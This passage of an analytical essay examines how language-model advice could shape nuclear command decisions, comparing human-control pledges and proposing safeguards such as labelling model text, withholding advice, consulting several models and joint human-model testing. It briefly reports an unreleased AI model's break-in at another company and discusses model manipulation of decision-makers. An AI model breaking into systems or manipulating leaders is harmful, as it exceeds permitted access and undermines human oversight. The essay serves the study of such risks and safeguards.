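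Singer also describes American and Pakistani leaders being taken in by AI-generated images online, which they reacted to and helped spread. Sharing a false image is very different from ordering an attack, but it suggests that high office does not make people good at spotting AI-generated material.

### A model inside NC3

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, lists as managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. A language model could most easily help with planning, by drafting options, and with monitoring, by summarizing many reports. Those options and summaries would then shape the decision, even though the model didn't make it.

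In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, said it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to complex and urgent situations. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) also reports that Cotton said a month later that if a president asked for something that needed planning, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He said he wanted AI for planning, intelligence products and tracking the condition of his forces, but that it must never make the decision. In March 2025 he told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" while remaining subordinate to humans.

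Whoever drafts the options influences the choice, so planning and deciding are less separate than Cotton's distinction implies. His example also matters for launch on warning. Blair estimated that a new option would take hours or days to prepare. If AI cut that to two minutes, a new option might fit within the president's seven minutes. This connection is an inference that Cotton did not make himself.

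Faster planning might help a president who wanted a smaller or later response than the prepared plans offered. But planners presumably spend some of the hours they now need on checks, such as whether the chosen forces can reach their targets and how many civilians would die. If a model drafts an option in two minutes, people must either check it much faster than they do now or take longer than two minutes to deliver it.

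At a conference in March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, who directed plans at the command that runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and ICBMs, said AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. Trevithick quotes him as saying speed was probably the most important benefit. AI could, for example, pick the fastest and safest path for a message from the president to the forces. Neuman also said a human must stay in the loop, because if someone had corrupted the data, there would be no way to know whether the AI's output was right.

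Human approval of the output does not solve that problem, because someone who sees only a summary cannot tell whether the data behind it are corrupt. In June 1980, the duty officers caught the false alarm because they could see the sensor readings on the same boards as the faulty totals. A human check inside NC3 therefore helps little unless the checker can see evidence that has not passed through the model.

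ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former Biden administration officials, goes further than the officers did. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, suggests that an advanced model could combine intelligence and force data faster than a staff can. It could also recommend options, for example by telling a president that some targets had already been destroyed or no longer mattered for the political aim. He presents these as possibilities, not plans. Satellites might confirm that a target had been destroyed, but whether it still mattered for the political aim is a matter of judgement. A president who heard the two claims together might treat both as facts.

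There is some disagreement about how far this has gone. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Six months earlier, Neuman had said that NC3 would have to include AI. Shanahan may have meant specific programmes, while Neuman was describing a goal. The United States is modernising NC3, and Agahi writes that AI could improve how its systems process, verify and present warning information, so the question of whether to use AI there will arise whether or not it is urgent now.

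Decision support in NC3 is therefore an official American aim, though the officers described it only in general terms. They did not say whether it would involve language models, so a model that writes the warning summary or the list of options is still only a possibility.

### Text that loses its origin

Shanahan's most immediate worry is language models that have no formal connection with nuclear weapons. US agencies are testing generative AI, and some of its output may end up in assessments used for nuclear planning, "sometimes without explicit attribution". The people making nuclear decisions might not know that AI had shaped their view of the situation.

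In one hypothetical case, an analyst asks a model to summarise 40 reports on an adversary's missile units. The model writes that the units' movements are consistent with preparations for an attack. The analyst finds this reasonable, edits the summary and signs it. An analyst at another agency gets a similar sentence from the same model and also approves it. A senior official reads both papers and, not knowing that both relied on the same model, tells the president that two agencies have independently reached the same conclusion.

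The mistaken belief that the reports are independent can make a large difference. Suppose the president starts with a 10% estimate of an attack, or odds of 1 to 9, and a report like this is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. The odds after each report are:

One report: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or about 31%

Two independent reports: 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, or 64%

If the second report only repeats the first, the right estimate is still 31%. The president's estimate of 64% would be just above the level at which participants in Burga's simulated crisis tended to launch.

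Caveats can also disappear as people shorten a text. If a caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each of four rewrites, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the president. Human-written text loses caveats this way too, but readers can ask the author what they meant. A model asked to explain a sentence it wrote earlier may produce a new justification for it.

Model-written advice could also reach a nuclear decision through conventional war plans. A planner might ask a model how an adversary would respond to an attack on a naval base, and the answer might persuade commanders that the attack was safe. If they went ahead and the adversary then prepared its nuclear forces, the president would face a nuclear crisis that the model had helped cause, even though no one had consulted it about nuclear weapons.

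Models could also help write plans for possible crises. Vaddi and Chris McGuire, his colleague in the Biden administration, spent much of their time in government preparing such "playbooks". Vaddi thinks a model's draft might be a decent starting point, as long as people then took over. But a first draft also determines which possibilities those people discuss. Officials who opened the playbook in a crisis two years later would probably take it for the government's considered view. The same could happen with conclusions from a wargame in which models played the adversary.

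An adversary could plant text as well. Shanahan expects hostile states to use language models for disinformation aimed at warning indicators or even internal military messages. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi says that researchers may have focused too much on such cyber risks, given that AI still has limited uses in nuclear decision support. McGuire points out that AI can also detect false material. That would help against a forged message, but less against the analyst's summary, which is a genuine document by a real official and may contain no false statements.

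Parts of this route are documented. Government staff use language models, and the Pentagon wants more AI in analysis and planning. But no one has publicly traced a model-written sentence from an analyst to a nuclear assessment. Even if this happened often, we would expect to find few cases, because the process removes the evidence of where the text came from. Shanahan's concern is hard to test from outside for the same reason, and he gives no example of it happening.

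### Whether the official promises cover advice

The main commitments to human control differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Commitment | What it covers | Effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | A human must take part |
| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | A human must take part |
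| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | None directly |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems, including those with AI | Humans must control and oversee these systems |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as a US official described it | Major military actions | None |

In a hypothetical case, a model writes a persuasive case for a nuclear strike, an officer approves it, and the president reads it and gives the order. None of the six commitments clearly rules this out. If the model sent the same text to the president without any officer seeing it first, the 2022 commitments would probably forbid that, and the UN resolution might. The other commitments would allow it, because the president still decides.

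The Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, commits the US to "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Vaddi says this was the first official policy of its kind among the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The word "informing" extends the commitment to advice, but the policy only requires a human to be involved and does not limit what a model may recommend or how strongly. It also applies only to "critical" actions, and few people would call a routine intelligence summary critical at the time of writing.

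McGuire's account suggests that the pledge was never meant to stop AI from giving advice. In 2021, an official commission on AI recommended that the government restrict AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls that when he proposed a pledge at the White House that year, Defense Department staff thought it odd because nobody was planning to let AI decide. He believes the pledge got into the review partly because the staff had bigger concerns. In the same ChinaTalk interview, he says AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" but that humans must make the decision itself.

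In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France similarly promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. He adds that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI contained much the same language, but the final version did not refer to nuclear weapons. That made it harder to get other countries to join a promise that covered advice.

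When Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this statement in their public accounts of the meeting. Vaddi calls it a success for diplomacy with China but would not call it an agreement. The statement is narrower than the 2022 American policy because it leaves out everything that informs the decision.

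Singer describes section 1638 as calling for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The section itself refers more specifically to "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Vaddi thinks this language goes beyond the earlier promises, because it might require a regional commander as well as the president to act. But the commander would act after the president had decided, when the advice had already had its effect. According to Vaddi, Congress also encouraged using machine learning for decision support, such as combining sensor data with intelligence, so it seems to have seen such advice as useful rather than something to restrict.

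The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. As quoted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. Because this applies to whole systems, not just one decision, it would cover a model that wrote warning summaries inside NC3, but not the analyst's summary, which comes from outside.

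Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against the resolution, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026). A General Assembly committee approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The briefing book records 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, which is presumably the Assembly's final vote. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

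The newest step came in November 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," he said in a television interview, as reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Bessent also spoke of military decisions that "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, "makes". That would allow a machine to decide while a human takes part in some unspecified way. An official text might be more precise.

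On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though the dialogue could cover it.

Nuclear-armed governments have thus agreed most readily on the point that requires the least change from them. Singer thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to promise that AI would not make the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither would ever have let it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments now need to turn this broad principle into working safeguards.

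### Would leaders listen?

Singer argues that humans will keep making nuclear decisions for political reasons. In his view, political leaders are very confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Voters would punish an elected leader who suggested it, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Russia may be a partial exception, because it has an automated back-up system in case an attack kills its leaders. McGuire thinks Russia has that system because Russians distrust their own chain of command, and he does not think the United States shares that problem.

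Singer's argument is convincing about handing over the decision but weaker about advice. He writes that leaders would not "blindly follow its advice contrary to their own judgment", but persuasion works by changing that judgement. A leader persuaded by a model no longer feels any conflict between its advice and their own view. The leader may also never learn that the advice came from a model.

Singer also mentions that only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". But the experiment with West Point cadets showed that what people say about AI in general is a poor guide to whether they will accept a specific answer.

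Vaddi also argues that using nuclear weapons is a political act, and that a president has to weigh things a targeting analysis leaves out, such as whether the enemy's people would go on fighting. If the decision were only a calculation, governments could have handed it to computers long ago. Leaders in the United States, the Soviet Union and China have had strong reasons to avoid using the weapons. Their reluctance is probably the best protection against persuasive advice, since a leader who badly wants to avoid nuclear war will need a lot of convincing to start one. But the decision still depends on facts, such as whether missiles are on the way, and even a reluctant president could act on false information.

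### Would better advice tempt a leader to strike first?

Contrary to Singer, Calabria (2026) argues in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that AI will make leaders overconfident. An overconfident leader, he argues, may believe an enemy's nuclear forces are easier to destroy than they are, which would make a first strike more tempting. He also argues that better AI may not solve the problem, since a system that makes fewer routine errors may be better at misleading people.

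He overstates how far AI has already come. He cites a 2018 RAND study, which suggested that by 2040 an AI could advise humans on escalation, and says this prediction has largely come true. As evidence, he points to AI that improves information flows, situational awareness and cybersecurity in nuclear command, but none of these is advice on escalation.

The evidence is stronger that machine advice can make people too confident, as chatbots did in the Wharton and Princeton experiments. But those experiments used puzzles with little at stake, and Maier and colleagues found no clear rise in confidence among people deciding on a donation.

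The weakest step in Calabria's argument is the one from overconfidence to a first strike. A strike that destroyed most of an enemy's weapons would still leave some for retaliation. If the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one, the probability of destroying them all is that chance raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
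|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose the true figure is 90% and a model convinces a leader that it is 99%. Even with this serious error, the leader should expect a 63% chance that at least one launcher would survive. To make the attack look safe, the model would have to persuade the leader that almost nothing could go wrong.

The table treats each launcher separately, but a model might persuade a leader with a single claim, such as that it had located every launcher or that a cyberattack would disable the enemy's command system. A leader who believed this would not think about 100 separate risks. Some experts already disagree about whether AI will make such claims credible. McGuire doubts that any country can rely on hiding large submarines over the next five to ten years, while Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to becoming transparent.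 Given this disagreement, a president would have difficulty judging a confident report that the enemy's submarines had been found.

Fear may be a more likely motive for a first strike than confidence. Almost any risk of retaliation makes a strike look terrible to a leader who expects peace to continue, but a leader who believes an attack is coming may accept a strike that destroys only part of the enemy's forces, because the alternative is being hit first. Advice that exaggerated the enemy's intention to attack could therefore be more dangerous than advice that exaggerated a first strike's chances of success. Burga's experiment tested something close to this, though with a scripted tool and few participants. Calabria also mentions that AI might reinforce people's tendency to act in a crisis. That part of his argument does not depend on anyone believing that a strike would succeed.

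### Could a model help leaders avoid escalation?

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, accepts that humans must decide but wants models to help them predict an enemy's reactions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines a war in which the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan. A model with information about China's leaders, aims and forces might produce the following forecast, which uses Peters's own illustrative numbers.

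| Chinese response | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| A nuclear attack on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

He also imagines a president who has ordered a nuclear response to a Chinese nuclear attack and wants to prevent further escalation. A commander could ask the model which option is most likely to end the war and which is most likely to lead to a larger nuclear war. In both cases, the forecast would be one input among several.

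Such a forecast could help planners who are thinking about ships and runways and might overlook the danger of nuclear retaliation. A 12% chance of it should make them stop. Planners could also use a model to argue the adversary's side, which a junior officer might avoid doing for fear of hurting their career.

But the same forecast could encourage the attack. A commander who had feared a 30% chance of nuclear retaliation would find 12% reassuring. The four listed responses also add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a cyberattack, a blockade or the sinking of an American ship. A real model might include these, but exact percentages can make any list look complete.

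Peters concludes that if models can predict an enemy's behaviour better than humans can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. But it is hard to find out whether they can. A single outcome can't show that a 12% forecast was wrong, so someone would have to compare many forecasts with what followed. Suppose a model put the chance of nuclear retaliation at 12% when the true chance was 24%. We would need to observe about 70 similar attacks on nuclear-armed states to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Almost no such attacks have occurred, and as Singer notes, there are no data on nuclear war for a model to learn from.

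Human experts have the same shortage of evidence, which is a reason to doubt their percentages as much as a model's. Researchers could still compare how well models and experts predict smaller events, such as China's responses to naval patrols or new sanctions. A model that did better than the experts would deserve some attention in a crisis, but planners would be assuming that its skill extended to nuclear use.

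## Safeguards proposed against undue influence

Nobody can yet show how accurate a model's advice on nuclear use would be, so most proposed safeguards are meant to stop people from accepting it too easily. Researchers have tested some of them on volunteers, but rarely on officers. Each safeguard also carries a risk, because an officer who distrusts the model can ignore correct advice. Ignoring a correct warning leaves people in the path of an attack, and ignoring a correct report that an alarm is false may help to start a war.

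### The price of distrust

Suppose a model gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and officers follow nine out of ten of each kind. The table compares two hypothetical safeguards.

| Effect of the safeguard | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8 | 18 |
| Officers follow half as much advice of every kind | 44 | 9 |
| Officers follow half as much wrong advice | 8 | 9 |

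General distrust prevents nine wrong acceptances but adds 36 wrong rejections. It therefore reduces harm overall only if accepting wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

General distrust of a model's advice probably helps when the advice is to launch. Accepting a false warning could start a nuclear war, while a president who rejected a true one might lose the ICBMs but could still retaliate from submarines. Distrust is dangerous when the model advises that an alarm is false, because leaders would then go on believing the alarm. Safeguards should therefore make it harder to act on advice to use force than on advice to wait. An adversary could exploit this by planting reassuring reports, so advice to wait needs some checking too.

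Many experiments report only how often people accept wrong advice. A safeguard can look good on that measure simply because people have stopped listening.

### Training the people who use the tool

Tao Burga recommends exercises in which users see the tool fail. The Federation of American Scientists' report on a workshop of 30 specialists, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), calls for training in critical thinking with AI systems under stress. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) of the US National Defense University wants military education to cover how people and machines interact.

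In Burga's simulated crisis, launches were about as rare among people who had seen the tool fail once as among people without a tool. But the tool was misleading in the final crisis too, so anyone who ignored it completely did well. The experiment therefore does not show whether the staged failure taught people to judge the tool's advice or just to disregard it.

The Wharton puzzle results are somewhat reassuring because participants who received money and feedback rejected more wrong answers while following slightly more right ones. This suggests that trainers should mix successes with failures and tell trainees immediately which were which. The failures should also vary. One exercise might contain a false alarm, another a missed attack, and another a fluent summary that omits the most important report.

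Training takes no time during a crisis, but people may forget it in a launch conference, so a short reminder should appear with the model's advice. In a crisis lasting days, trained staff could better decide which claims to check. The main drawback is that training takes up exercise time, which senior officials have been reluctant to give, and a president might never attend. Nobody has tested how long the training's protective effect lasts.

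General education about AI has weaker support. In the nine-country aircraft experiment, people who knew a little about AI deferred to it more than those who knew least or most. A short course might therefore leave officers at the level of knowledge where people deferred most, although the experiment only measured what people already knew and did not test the effect of teaching them. Training in specific habits may be more useful, such as asking a model for an assessment without revealing which answer the officer expects.

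Participants in the Federation's workshop also worried that people who rely on AI will lose their own skills and panic if the system fails. Regular exercises without the tool would address both problems, though work would be slower on those days.

Ankit Panda suggests screening as well as training. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he proposes expanding the US Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons, as AI spreads into nuclear command. One of his reasons is that some people's behaviour has reportedly changed after they interacted with AI systems. Screening might catch an officer who had become unusually dependent on a chatbot. But it would do little about ordinary persuasion, which works on most people, and it would not cover an elected president.

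### Judging first and hearing the other side

Buçinca and colleagues reduced people's reliance on wrong advice with methods that included making them decide before they saw any advice. In a slow crisis, software could withhold a model's assessment until each analyst had entered an estimate and a reason for it. A commander could then see how much the analysts changed their estimates after reading the assessment.

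Some people could also follow the rule within minutes. In Blair's timetable, warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way four minutes after launch, and they could do so before seeing any model's output. The president has no comparable moment, but the briefer could at least give the sensor readings first and ask for questions before making a recommendation. This would take perhaps half a minute.

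People who form a judgement before seeing advice can still be swayed by it. Participants in the aircraft experiment all answered before seeing the advice, and many still switched. People may also cling to a mistaken first answer, as experienced radiologists did when they ignored correct advice from AI. A busy analyst might also type any number just to unlock the model's assessment.

Another procedure would require each recommendation to come with a case against it. Intelligence services have long assigned people to argue against the prevailing view. In a crisis lasting days, a team that had not used the model could write a full counterargument. In a launch conference, participants would have time for only a sentence or two, such as "Radar should have confirmed this by now and has not."

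The evidence that dissent works as a safeguard is indirect. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, corrections reversed the effect of conspiracy arguments. In the Princeton number puzzle, random examples helped more people than examples chosen to contradict their guesses. A fair sample of the evidence may therefore work better than a deliberate attack on the recommendation.

A rule requiring dissent from all advice could backfire, because if the recommendation was to wait, someone would have to present the president with the best case for launching. The rule would be safer if it applied only to recommendations to escalate. It would achieve little if the same model wrote both the recommendation and the dissent, since both could omit the same fact.

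### Marking model-written text

Labeling AI-generated text, and keeping the label as the text moves up the chain of command, could address Shanahan's concern about AI output entering nuclear assessments without attribution. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report, which followed a meeting of more than 60 specialists, also calls for "auditable lines of accountability" in nuclear uses of AI.

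Labelling advice as machine-generated may not, on its own, make readers more sceptical. West Point cadets were about as willing to change their answers on a machine's advice as on a human's. Israeli personnel were warier of the machine, but general wariness can also lead people to reject good advice.

The stronger reason for marking is that it stops readers from counting one source twice, as in the earlier example of two agencies whose analysts used the same model. A useful mark would therefore identify the model and the reports it was given. Staff could trace these back to the original evidence if a crisis lasted days, but in a crisis lasting minutes, a president could use at most a one-line note that both warnings came from the same model.

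Marking would be tedious and would depend on honesty. An analyst might leave out the label to get credit for the work, or because they believed they had edited the text enough to make it unnecessary. The label would also be lost when someone repeated an argument aloud from memory. If nearly every document involved some AI, readers would stop noticing the labels.

### Changing what the tool shows

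Showing the tool's inputs is the best-supported change to the tool. Duty officers used visible sensor readings to catch the false alarm of June 1980, and explanations that were easy to check reduced overreliance in the maze experiments.

Displaying the inputs helps only if somebody has the time and a reason to examine them. In the 2026 war against Iran, AI greatly shortened the time US forces needed to find targets. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents this conventional strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them.

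In a crisis that lasts only minutes, the display should be a short, fixed list that shows a blank wherever a sensor has reported nothing. The list should be fixed because a model that selected the inputs could show those that supported its conclusion. In a slower crisis, the tool could link each claim to the original report. That would give people more to read, and a long list might lead them to rely on the summary again.

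A tool could also show how uncertain its answers are. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a model's answers more accurately when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. For a nuclear attack, though, developers have no real cases to check that confidence against. It would be more honest for a warning tool to give the record of similar alarms, for instance that about nine in 100 would be real, in a line that takes seconds to read. But people tend to adopt a machine's stated confidence as their own, so a badly chosen number could do more harm than giving no number.

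Having the model abstain when it is unsure goes further, and would be valuable early in a warning. But the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues suggests that abstaining could lead experts to trust a tool without good reason. It could also leave a president without help when it is most needed, so staff would need to practise working without the tool.

The Federation's 2026 report proposes "tightly bounded roles" for decision-support tools. A strict version would let a model describe a situation but not recommend an action. Nobody appears to have tested this in a nuclear scenario.

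A description can still persuade readers through what it includes, as the invented alarm paragraph did even though it contained no false numbers. Tools built for one narrow task carry less of this risk. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault. Engineers can test how well such tools do their one task, and the tools could help officers dismiss a false alarm within minutes.

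Limits on a tool's role tend to loosen over time. A model that summarises maintenance reports today could summarise warnings next year without anyone deciding that it should. To prevent this, the Federation's report recommends "firebreaks", which would require new review, testing and authorisation before a tool took on a more sensitive task. These steps would cause delays, and officers might bypass the rule by pasting warning data into a tool approved for something else.

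### Instructions that curb escalation

*Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), a commentary by two fellows at RSIS in Singapore, argues that any model used in nuclear doctrine should have a bias towards de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter showed that a short instruction could produce a similar bias in a small model. Their two most effective changes, setting a low temperature and instructing the model to consider de-escalation, each cut violent escalation by more than 80%.

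The simulated crises still got worse. By the 14th day, the average escalation score was 6.5 with the instruction and 11.1 without it. Elbaum and Panter also suggest letting the model retrieve documents about escalation and training it further on specialist material, but they tested neither method. Retrieval may not help much, since their short summary of escalation research had little effect.

Instructions take little effort to write and work as fast as the model does, so they suit crises of any length. But someone who wanted bolder options could easily delete them, and they might fail under a deadline, as GPT-5.2's restraint seemed to.

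A bias towards de-escalation could also make a model less believable. If leaders knew that it understated threats, they might raise all its estimates, including the accurate ones. It would be better to estimate the chance of an attack as accurately as possible and apply the bias only to the options the model presents. The model could then report a 60% chance of attack while listing ways to wait safely before ways to strike.

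### Consulting several models

If a military ran several separate AI systems in parallel, as Burga recommends, agreement among them would be stronger evidence than one system's warning, but the advantage shrinks the more often they make the same mistakes.

Suppose a president puts the chance of an attack at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each of three models warns in 80% of cases when an attack is coming and in 20% of cases when it is not. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three warn is:

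With an attack coming: 0.8³ = 0.512

With no attack coming: 0.2³ = 0.008

Agreement is 64 times as likely if an attack is coming. The odds become 1/9 × 64 = 64/9, or about 88%.

Now suppose the models share some errors. In half of all cases, something they have in common, such as a misleading report or a bias in their training text, makes them all give the same answer. That answer is right as often as a single model's would be. In the other half, they judge independently. The chance that all three warn is now:

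With an attack coming: (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.512) = 0.656

With no attack coming: (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.008) = 0.104

Agreement is only about 6.3 times as likely if an attack is coming, and the odds become 1/9 × 6.3 ≈ 0.7.

| Who warns | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| One model | 31% |
| Three models that share a judgement half the time | 41% |
| Three models that share a judgement one time in ten | 69% |
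| Three independent models | 88% |

Even a small overlap in the models' errors matters, because when all three raise a false alarm, the cause is nearly always an error they share. Developers could measure the overlap by giving the models several hundred exercises and counting how often all three raise a false alarm. This would happen in 0.8% of the exercises without an attack if their errors were independent, and in about 10% if the models shared a judgement half the time.

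Different models' errors probably overlap a good deal, since the models learn from much of the same public text and would receive the same intelligence, so buying from three companies would not guarantee independent advice. Giving each model data from different sensors would help more. US warning procedures already apply this principle by requiring two sources that rely on different physics.

In a launch conference, a president could use only a count of how many models agreed. Over several days, staff could study why the models disagreed, which may be the most useful information the models provide. But disagreement could also let a leader pick whichever answer supported an existing preference.

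Asking one model the same question several times takes fewer resources. It would reveal inconsistent advice, which was common in the nuclear benchmark, but not a bias present in every answer.

### Testing before adoption

Benchmarks can help a military reject a model before anyone relies on it. Jensen and colleagues found large differences between models, so the choice of model matters. But a model can look restrained in one test and not in another, as GPT-5.2 did.

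Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 meeting described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. The meeting's report therefore recommends designing tests for each nuclear use, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation and changes in performance over time. It also recommends testing the people and the model together under realistic conditions.

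Testing people and the model together matters most for persuasion. A model that gives bad advice in 5% of cases may be tolerable if officers catch nearly all of it, but dangerous if they find it convincing. Tests should count both the wrong advice that officers accept and the right advice that they reject. They should also include deadlines, because a team that does well over two days may do badly in seven minutes.

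Even a large test leaves some doubt. If a team made no serious mistake in 300 independent exercises, the true rate could still be about 1%:

3 ÷ 300 = 1% (a standard approximation for 95% confidence)

Each new version of the model would require more exercises. Testers would also need access to classified systems, and the report says that the government may have to create secure ways for developers and operators to work together. At the 2025 workshop, participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. That may have changed since, but without such a standard, testers have no agreed way to decide whether a model has passed.

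### Persuasion thresholds at OpenAI and Google

AI laboratories publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the protections a model needs once it has them. OpenAI and Google have both listed persuasion or manipulation among these abilities, but only Google still has a threshold for it.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated each risk from low to critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework. The company said it would instead handle the risk by limiting the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and applying its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

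OpenAI now tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. Political persuasion usually works slowly, and opponents can answer it. The harm from advice that led to a nuclear launch would be sudden and impossible to undo, so such advice fits the last criterion better than election propaganda does.

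Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the change might mean OpenAI now treats persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI's new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. A military version of a model might well be fine-tuned.

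Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the framework again. The reasons given were a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and an unreleased model's break-in at another company, so there is no particular reason to expect persuasion to return to it. In October 2026, OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, which now says models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

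Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings in a way likely to cause severe harm. Google must then reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model.

Nuclear advice fits the definition, but the reasoning behind the definition does not apply to nuclear command. Google justifies a moderate level of security for such models partly because it expects manipulation to cause harm slowly and society to be able to defend itself. Neither would be true in a launch conference. Google may also treat a small, private deployment as less risky than a public one, but in nuclear command a single user could matter more than millions. The threshold also concerns deliberate misuse, whereas an officer who asked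 for honest advice and received a misleading argument would not have misused the model.

Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a way to measure manipulation. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a condition without AI or to a model steered towards manipulation, explicitly or not. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again and observe behaviour. The comparison could show whether a model manipulates people without being explicitly told to, which is the more likely danger in a staff tool.

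Thresholds apply before a model is released and cannot help once a crisis has begun. No evidence shows that thresholds have prevented harmful persuasion. Their main weakness is that the company that sets a threshold can also remove it, as OpenAI did.

### A moratorium and shared standards

Burga and the two RSIS fellows want governments to keep language models out of nuclear decision support until researchers understand them better. Burga's proposal also covers other AI models whose workings people cannot inspect, including some used for early warning. A ban that broad might stop software that reduces false alarms, a problem that limiting the ban to language models would avoid.

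A moratorium would work equally well whether a crisis lasted minutes or days, because NC3 would contain no tool to consult. It would probably have little downside at present. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop said the United States used older kinds of AI in parts of its nuclear forces, but it was unclear whether the country was considering generative AI. The downside would grow if language models became better than staff at spotting errors in a warning.

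Elbaum and Panter consider restrictions premature and expect governments to use the models regardless. Such use would be the moratorium's main gap, because a ban inside NC3 would not stop an adviser from asking a chatbot or an analyst from pasting in a model's summary. The moratorium would also need a condition for ending, such as officers and the model passing a test together. Otherwise, it might lapse as soon as someone wanted the tool.

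Nuclear-armed states could also agree on shared standards. The 2025 workshop report suggests starting with common terms and small confidence-building measures. The 2026 report also recommends building norms gradually, because its participants saw no ready-made AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system. One useful standard would extend existing promises of human control to cover advice, for example by ruling out model-written recommendations to launch.

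Other states could not easily verify such a promise, because software is easy to copy and hide and no state wants outsiders inspecting its NC3. Talks might still reduce suspicion. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that states would assume the worst about one another's systems, for example, that a rival had linked its warning sensors to an automatic launch. A government could ask about this through an established channel if a crisis lasted days, but if it had only minutes, it would have to rely on what both sides had already agreed.

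### More time to decide

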